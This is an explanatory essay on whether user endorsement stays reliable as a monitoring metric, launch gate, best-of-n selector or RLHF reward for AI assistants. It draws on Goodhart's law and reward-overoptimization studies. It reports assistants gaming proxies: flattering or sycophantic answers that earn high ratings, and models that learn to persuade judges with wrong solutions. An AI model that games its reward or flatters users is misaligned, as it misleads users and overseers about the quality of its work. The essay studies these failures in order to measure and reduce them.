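# User endorsement as a monitoring metric or a training reward for AI assistants

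## What endorsement measures, and four ways to use it

User endorsement is a person's later judgement, on reflection, that the way they relied on an AI assistant was good for them. Companies that make assistants have mostly collected quicker signals, such as thumbs-up ratings, minutes spent in the app, and whether the person returns the next week. Endorsement takes longer to collect, but it is closer to what some of these companies say they want. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's assistant Claude should behave, describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it. The same answer may be a disservice to someone who wants to become a better programmer, even if both people are equally pleased with it on the day.

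OpenAI described a similar aim in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it was trying to measure long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". A few months earlier, it had withdrawn an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model and promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback.

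Engagement metrics such as time spent, clicks and return visits record behaviour, and a person can return every day out of habit to something they wish they used less. An immediate rating, such as a thumbs-up, records a judgement, but the user makes it before living with the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs, or was handing value judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common kind appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received thumbs-up at a higher rate than normal. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

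Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found a comparable split in a small experiment. They asked 200 crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer supplied the interpretation or decision outright, and the other came from a model the researchers had trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. The raters preferred the outright answer, but chose the other when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. They were judging answers to other people's questions, so this is only a hint about what users would endorse three months later.

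Endorsement also differs from benefit, meaning whether the reliance was in fact good for the user. People may not know enough about their own habits to judge them. Cheng and colleagues also gave 52 people an analysis of their own chat histories, and 35 expressed surprise at it. After seeing it, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less than they would like. They would probably have said they were more content with their use if they had been surveyed before they saw the analysis.

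Users may never consider some of an assistant's effects when they judge it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. One group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the control group for one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and increased the time people spent socializing, apparently because they went to other people for help. Someone who relies on an assistant to draft emails could sincerely endorse that reliance without ever connecting it to seeing less of their colleagues.

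Self-reports carry some information about an assistant's quality. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback on whether an assistant was right relied on good and bad assistants alike. Their ratings still reflected quality somewhat, and in one experiment they correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had made fewer false statements. But they could not tell whether a false statement was an honest mistake or the result of an instruction to mislead them.

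### Four uses of one survey

Suppose a company surveys 400 randomly chosen users of each version of its AI assistant, three months after they began using it. The company asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they endorse the way they have relied on the assistant, and averages the answers into one endorsement score per version. A typical version scores 60. (These figures, and those based on them below, are invented for illustration.) The company can use the scores in four ways.

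| Use | What the score helps to choose | How often | Who or what chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Nothing automatically; staff may decide to investigate a drop | Every survey round, perhaps quarterly | Staff who read the chart |
| Launch gate | Which finished model to release, or whether to release one at all | Every release, a few times a year | Managers, under a rule |
| Best-of-n | Which of n drafted answers the user sees | Every message | A program that compares predicted scores |
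| Reinforcement-learning reward | Which behaviours become more likely in the model itself | Every training update, often thousands per model | The training algorithm |

A launch gate built on this survey would be slow. The maker would have to run an A/B test, giving the candidate to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old version, and then wait three months for answers. That is feasible but awkward for a company with several releases a year. The survey is too slow for best-of-n, where the assistant has to pick an answer within seconds, and reinforcement learning needs far more scores than any survey could supply. Both need a model that predicts endorsement.

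Such a predictor is a kind of reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict the score a person would give an answer. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the model learns to give that answer the higher number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built their reward models from GPT-3-type language models by adding an output that returns a single number. An endorsement predictor would learn from survey answers instead, which is harder because one rating covers three months of conversations and the model has to infer which of them influenced it.

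Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to change the assistant. Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text. The model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each round starts from the altered assistant, so small shifts accumulate. Best-of-n leaves the assistant unchanged and only picks among answers it could already have written. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but that human feedback is still central and most preference data captures short-term preferences. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that extracts whatever increase in reward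 is available. Since the reward model's score is at best correlated with what users want, some of that increase can be worthless to them. Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Here the model scores higher on new prompts too, but the score is the wrong target.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The best-known version is from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the collapse happens or how much pressure it takes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's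 Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, distinguishes four mechanisms. Each involves a goal and a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For the assistant maker, the goal is benefit and the proxy is the endorsement score.

**Regressional.** Choosing the highest score also selects for whatever else raised it. If the maker surveys users of ten versions and releases the winner, part of the winner's lead is probably luck in who answered. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable whenever the proxy is inexact. In his post, Garrabrant also ranks it as by far the most benign, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet.

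**Extremal.** A relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Among versions of an assistant that score between 55 and 65, higher endorsement might go with clearer explanations and better decisions. A version that scores 95 might have reached that score by taking over so much of its users' thinking that they can no longer tell what they would have managed alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

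**Causal.** The maker intervenes on something that accompanies benefit but doesn't produce it. Suppose good decisions make users confident, and confident users endorse their reliance. If the maker changes the assistant to reassure everyone, confidence and endorsement rise while decisions stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant's crudest example is a teacher who simply changes the grades. The maker's equivalent would be to send the survey just after the assistant has done something impressive.

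In the **adversarial** form, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. For example, a product team whose bonus depends on the endorsement score could leave users who cancelled their subscriptions out of the sample. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law, which holds that relying more on a social indicator for decisions increases the pressure to corrupt it. The model could also be the adversary. Gao and colleagues thought the systems they studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not apply to systems that could.

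The regressional and extremal forms can arise from selection alone, meaning a choice among existing options, while the causal form requires an intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a person who picks an algorithm by its results on test inputs. Picking the algorithm does not change how it performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise.

### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows how much damage selection does by itself. Write each version's score as

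S = B + b + e

where B is benefit, b is bias and e is sampling error, all in survey points and all measured as differences from the average version. Bias is whatever raises or lowers endorsement without changing benefit, such as a flattering tone, and it affects the whole sample in the same direction. Sampling error comes from having asked these 400 people and not another 400. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of 400 has a standard error of 20/√400, or 1 point. More respondents would shrink e towards zero. They would do nothing to b.

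Now suppose that B, b and e are independent of one another and Gaussian (distributed along the bell curve). The maker sees a version that scores s points above average and wants to know how much of that lead to expect as benefit. The answer is a fixed share, k:

k = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(b) + Var(e))

To find the expected benefit at a given score, we choose k so that B − kS is uncorrelated with S. Because B, b and e are independent, the covariance of B with S is Var(B), and Var(S) is the sum of the three variances. The covariance of B − kS with S is therefore Var(B) − k·Var(S), which is zero when k = Var(B)/Var(S). For jointly Gaussian quantities, zero correlation implies independence, so B − kS averages zero at every score, and the expected benefit at score s is ks.

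Suppose the standard deviations across versions are 3 points for benefit, 2 for bias and 1 for sampling error. The variances are then 9, 4 and 1, so k is 9/14, about 64%. If the winning version scores 67 against an average of 60, the maker should expect 4.5 of those 7 points to be benefit, 2 to be bias and 0.5 to be sampling error. Surveying every user instead of 400 would eliminate the sampling error but raise k only to 9/13, about 69%.

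Optimizing harder for such a score keeps increasing the benefit, though the score overstates the gain by more and more. With these numbers, the best of 4 versions leads the average by 3.9 points, of which 2.5 are benefit. The best of 100 leads by 9.4, of which 6.0 are benefit, and the best of 1,000 by 12.1, of which 7.8 are benefit. Gao and colleagues proved the same identity for a proxy equal to the true value plus independent noise, and showed that it holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded instead of Gaussian. They concluded that if regressional Goodhart were the only kind at work, the true value would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments the true value rose and then fell, so there must have been another cause.

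The share k also depends on the pool of versions, so the maker can't treat it as a fixed property of the questionnaire. If years of good decisions leave only candidates with nearly the same benefit, so that the variance in benefit is 1 instead of 9, k drops to one sixth even though nobody has gamed anything.

### What it takes for benefit to fall

For benefit to decline as selection gets stronger, one of the assumptions has to fail. There are at least three ways.

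Bias may have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scores.

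Survey scores capped at 100 cannot have a true power-law tail, but a rare, large bias can cause similar harm. Suppose one version in a thousand has a charming manner that adds 30 points to its score and nothing to its benefit. A set of 100 versions usually contains none like this, and the top scorer's expected benefit is about 5.5 points above average. A set of 1,000 probably contains one, which wins even though its expected benefit is only average. The top scorer's expected benefit therefore falls to about 3.3 points above average. Selecting from ten times as many versions has made users worse off, though still better off than with the average version. The predictor used for best-of-n or reinforcement learning need not be capped at 100.

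The relation between score and benefit may also change outside the range where the maker observed it, which is the extremal form again. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main cause of the decline they measured. They give the example of a reward model that is trained on data in which longer answers are always better, and that keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

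Finally, bias may directly reduce benefit. For example, an assistant that agrees with a bad plan pleases its user and leaves the plan uncorrected. The covariance of benefit with the score then becomes Var(B) + Cov(B, b), and if the second term is negative enough, higher scores predict lower benefit from the first step of selection. This can happen only if bias varies more across the options than benefit does, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size. With a standard deviation of 3 for benefit and 2 for bias, the covariance between them is at worst −6, which does not outweigh the variance of 9. With a standard deviation of 5 for bias and a correlation of −0.8, each extra point of endorsement predicts about 0.27 points less benefit.

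The effect of choosing by endorsement therefore depends heavily on the options the maker is choosing among. A few finished models from one company may differ little in how much they flatter users, but reinforcement learning explores a much wider range of behaviours and can produce ones that no earlier version showed.

### Measuring how hard the maker pushes

To compare weak and strong optimization, researchers need to measure how far each has moved behaviour. They usually use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's new probability and q is its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

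When a user asks whether to accept a job offer, an assistant might either give a verdict or help the user weigh the options. If it starts out doing each half the time and optimization raises verdicts to 90%, the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If it always gave verdicts, the divergence would be 0.69 nats. Making a rare behaviour common requires a larger divergence. An assistant that went from giving verdicts 1% of the time to 50% would have moved 1.61 nats. A dashboard leaves the divergence at zero until somebody acts on it.

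KL divergence is a limited measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. Some changes increase it without affecting the score, such as writing "while" instead of "whilst". A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. For example, if an assistant began flattering only people who were about to make a serious mistake, the KL divergence would barely rise.

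### Two questions in one claim

The claim to test is that endorsement stays informative when a company uses it on a dashboard, to decide whether to launch, or to pick among answers, but becomes less informative when the company trains on it. This claim conflates two questions. The first is whether higher scores still go with more benefit among the options currently available. The second is whether users are better off than if the company had ignored the score.

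Whether the endorsement score is informative and whether choosing the higher score helps users are separate questions. After a launch gate has worked well for years, the candidates may be so similar in benefit that the score can hardly rank them, even though every one of those launches helped users. If flattery raises the score and harms users enough to outweigh anything good the score reflects, a high score is a useful warning, but a company that releases the top scorer does harm. A dashboard needs only an informative score. The other three uses choose the option with the higher score, so that choice must also leave users better off.

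## How much optimization a learned score can bear

Nobody has yet measured how reliable endorsement remains as a company optimizes harder for it. The nearest evidence comes from reward models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Testing these models with real people is expensive, because researchers need many judgements at every level of optimization to detect small changes in quality. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people, and several later studies have copied their design.

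### An experiment with a known truth

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score, called the gold reward, is defined as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair, which produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

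They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant for the proxy score and measured the gold reward. They used either best-of-n, with n as high as 60,000, or reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, while the proxy score kept climbing.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a weak proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100 answers, it scored a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris highest. That score was almost four times as high as the score for "A sponge", though the tornado sentence had a lower gold reward than an average answer. Among 30,000 answers, it scored a dull sentence about potholes highest, and that sentence had a higher gold reward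 than "A sponge". Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimization by the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, d = √KL. They found that the gain in gold reward over the starting model followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

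Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves and vary by method and proxy. Roughly, α describes how much each step of optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Gao and colleagues attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the proxy gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

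Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

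The best-of-n formula has particularly good support. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They made no advance prediction for reinforcement learning, though a curve fitted to the early part of a run also predicted the later part.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further. More training data also helped, although the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter assistant started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

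### How far best-of-n moves an assistant

For best-of-n there is a simple formula for the KL divergence. Replace each possible answer's score with its percentile u, so that a random answer has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n answers then has the probability density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so

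KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers often treated this as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the assistant is unlikely to repeat an answer among its n attempts, as with long free-text answers. If only two answers are possible and equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

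The table below combines this formula with Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law. The coefficients are invented. Both proxies have α = 1, but the good one has β = 0.2 and the poor one has β = 0.5. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain with the good proxy | Gain with the poor proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | −0.52 |
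| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 | −1.84 |

With the good proxy, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. Best-of-16 already achieves 79% of that gain. Going past the peak loses little at first, since 60,000 candidates still give 93% of the peak gain, and it would take about 200 billion to reduce the gain to zero. With the poor proxy, the gain peaks at 0.5 when n is about 6 and falls to zero by about n = 150. Users who get the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers are then worse off than if the assistant had sent its first draft.

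The proxy score rises in both of these situations, so a company can't use it to tell which one it is in. When the quality of the proxy is in doubt, a small n is safer and can still be useful. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost to human preferences.

### Comparing selection with training

As KL divergence increases, gold reward rises and falls much more slowly under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler, because it takes far more KL divergence to achieve the same result. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, and each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many candidates. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general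 point that distance alone can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. So their results don't show that training makes a score unreliable when it would have stayed reliable under selection. They do suggest that, in practice, a training run can go far past the peak just by continuing, whereas best-of-n soon needs too much computation to go much further.

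Developers often try to prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, and the gold reward at any given divergence was no better than without it. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds a theoretical reason not to rely on the penalty. If the reward's errors have heavy tails, some assistants can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Relaxing the penalty allows the best-scoring assistants to become more and more useful when the errors have light tails.

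Gao and colleagues deliberately left out an important source of error. Their labels were correct by definition, so they measured only how far the proxy departed from the labels. With real people, the labels can also depart from what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. In the case of endorsement, their curves describe how a predictor of survey answers diverges from those answers, but not the additional bias that separates the answers from benefit.

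### Retraining the reward model

Since proxies are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new judgements on the optimized assistant's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if α and β stay the same and the distances add up from one round to the next. After k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, the gain is

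R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd·log k, which is equivalent to replacing α with α + β log k. Making that substitution in the formula for the peak multiplies both the best distance and the gain there by k, so three rounds would triple the largest attainable gain. Gao and colleagues noted that this can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons seems to reduce overoptimization for only a few rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter assistant, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and new comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

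Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons also clearly beat a single round, so fresh data helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Restarting each round from the original assistant was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization even with a better reward model, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

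### How much a given amount of data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M.

Their theory starts from a fixed collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant. The company knows the results of M comparisons, whose pairs it picked without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. Then no method of using those results can raise the average gold reward by more than

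σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof has two parts. The part about K uses the standard inequality that the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Here f is t times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the old average, for some positive number t. Rewards are Gaussian under the old distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. If Δ is the gain in average reward, the inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

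The second limit depends on M because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside them yields an average reward. At best, the data could identify the top answer among about 2pM. The highest of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the limit. The 1 inside the logarithm allows for choosing an average answer when none of the compared ones is better.

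The bound is nearly tight. With M comparisons, a company could compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which reveals their full ranking. When M is large, choosing from that ranking comes within a factor of √2 of the bound.

This theory predicts a plateau, but by itself it doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Suppose the proxy scored every answer at exactly its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average gold reward would then equal the average proxy score under any amount of selection, and optimizing past the limit would waste effort but do no harm. The harm comes from proxies that give some unfamiliar answers much higher scores than the data justify.

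To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward.

For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence for logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root, because a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

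The experiments used no human labels and did not train an assistant. Instead of reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to the high-scoring answers among 8,192 existing ones, which is an idealized version of training with a KL penalty. The peaks are also somewhat optimistic, because each was found by looking at the gold reward. A company that can't see the gold reward has to guess where to stop, and will usually end up below the peak.

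Suppose that 1% of possible answers are relevant to a given prompt, so p = 0.01, and that K is large enough not to be the limit. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations of gold reward. With 1,000,000, it is 4.5, or about 37% higher. To use the extra data, the company would also have to optimize harder. With best-of-n, it would have to raise n from about 545 to about 54,000 for the KL budget to match the new limit.

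### When a more accurate judge is a worse teacher

The reward models discussed so far return a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the answers and writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning about it. An endorsement predictor could take this form, reading a user's conversations and predicting their survey answer. The obvious way to choose among such predictors is to test which best predicts survey answers it hasn't seen.

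Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that this kind of test can pick the wrong judge. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge short stories, some giving only a verdict and others reasoning first. They then used these judges to train assistants with direct preference optimization, in which the assistant writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on stories.

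The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced assistants with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons out of three. Assistants trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. Among versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better assistant than a later one with 82.3%.

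These results don't establish that reasoning makes judges worse. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and the gold evaluator was a verdict-only model from the same family, which may have biased it toward the verdict-only side. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line. The safer conclusion is that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples isn't enough to predict how good a reward it will be. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for the opposite view, that proxies with equal test error would hold up equally well under optimization.

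Larger judges did help fairly consistently. Among the verdict-only judges, the one with 14 billion parameters produced the best results for a 4-billion-parameter assistant. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) also found that larger judges were harder to fool. That study trained assistants with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using language-model judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer.

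The assistants mostly learned to be more convincing. When a 3-billion-parameter judge trained the smaller assistant, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached nearly 100% and accuracy fell to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed at 33%. This judge accepted a solution from the larger assistant that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

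Across all 12 pairings of judge and assistant, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The larger assistant improved by about 5 points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even then, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, though its decline can. These results show that optimizing the proxy may not help even early in training. If a judge accepts many bad answers at the start, training can immediately produce more of them.

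### What a few thousand surveys can support

Endorsement data will be scarce. If a company surveys 400 users of each of ten versions, it has 4,000 ratings. Pairing each rating with one other gives 2,000 comparisons, about the number at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to do better than chance. Their comparisons were also much easier to learn from, because each was between two answers to the same prompt, while a survey comparison is between two people who each have three months of conversations and their own habits of filling in forms.

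Aouad and colleagues' bound is too loose at this scale. With p = 0.01, it allows a gain of up to 2.7 standard deviations from 2,000 comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies gained very little from that many. The bound assumes that the company extracts all the information in the comparisons, but a reward model first has to learn what distinguishes good answers at all. An endorsement predictor built from 4,000 surveys would probably behave more like the poor proxy in the table, or worse. Using it to choose the best of four answers might do some good, but using it to choose from hundreds, or for a long course of reinforcement learning, would be reckless.

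Collecting more surveys would help most at the beginning, when the predictor is close to chance. After that, the predictor improves roughly logarithmically, so each extra survey adds less than the one before. Each round of retraining on fresh surveys takes at least three months. If the gains level off after three rounds, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, the company would need at least nine months to get there, and users' needs may have changed by then.

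A small number of surveys may be more useful for finding out when to stop optimizing. A company with a predictor trained on some more plentiful signal could give one group of users the assistant's first answer, another the predictor's top choice of 4 answers, and a third its top choice of 16, then survey 400 people in each group three months later. If survey responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would detect a true difference of 4 points between two groups about four times in five. Those 1,200 surveys would be too few to train a predictor, but enough to detect a sizeable drop in endorsement as the number of candidate answers increases. The company could not detect bias this way, because bias can raise the score in all three groups.

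## Using endorsement only to watch

If nobody acts on an endorsement score, the score can't change the assistant. Users get the same answers whether the score is 60 or 50, and nobody picks a version of the assistant because bias happened to inflate its score. This is a sound argument for monitoring endorsement, but it shows only that the score will stay as accurate as it was at the start, and it no longer applies once someone uses the score to make a decision.

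### A score can mislead before anyone optimizes it

The best evidence so far on how users rate an assistant that may be harming them comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe for the risk that users would form distorted beliefs or hand over their judgements or decisions to the assistant. On a set of conversations that people had also graded, more than 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one step of the human grade. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

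The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Overall, risky conversations received thumbs-up more often than average. When the transcript showed that harm had occurred, thumbs-up were much rarer than average if users had judged or acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, but still more common than average if they had taken on a false belief. In the December sample, most people who had acted on a false belief continued to believe it, although some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

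These ratings fall short of a follow-up survey. Each covers a whole conversation, and the low ones partly result from the method, because the main sign that people had acted against their values was that they said so. The ratings would miss someone who regretted a message but never returned to the chat. Still, the split suggests that a survey three months later would catch many of the regretted messages but would probably miss the person who is now convinced that a colleague is spying on them and may be grateful to the assistant for confirming it.

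A steady bias does little harm when a company uses scores only for monitoring. As Wahi points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves their order unchanged, so the company can still tell a good quarter from a bad one. But a bias that shifts can mislead the company. Suppose 80% of users rely on the assistant for work and score it 65, while 20% rely on it for personal advice and score it 40, for an average of 60. If half of the second group stops using the assistant, the average rises to 62.2, though nobody's experience has improved.

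Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but they couldn't determine why. Anthropic had released new models around that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings might also have changed, or those people might have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Breaking a score down by topic helps. Anthropic did this with a classifier that doesn't depend on users' opinions and checks, among other things, whether Claude pushes back and holds its position when challenged. In a passage from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of personal guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

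### How a watched number gets into the model

Companies build dashboards to act on them. A monitored metric can influence a launch, as it did with the GPT-4o update, as well as many smaller decisions. Suppose endorsement slips from 60 to 57. An engineer suspects that the assistant has become curt and rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation. The team gives the new prompt to 400 users and keeps it if they report higher endorsement than a control group. The next quarter, the team compares two filters for the training data and keeps the one whose model gets higher endorsement. Later it does the same with hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, such as the size of each update. Endorsement then affects the model's weights through the team's choice of filter and hyperparameters, even though the training algorithm never receives an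 endorsement score.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the same process as evolution across generations of models. In the paper, selection pressure is how much a model's measured performance counts when developers decide whether to reuse its data or architecture in the next generation.

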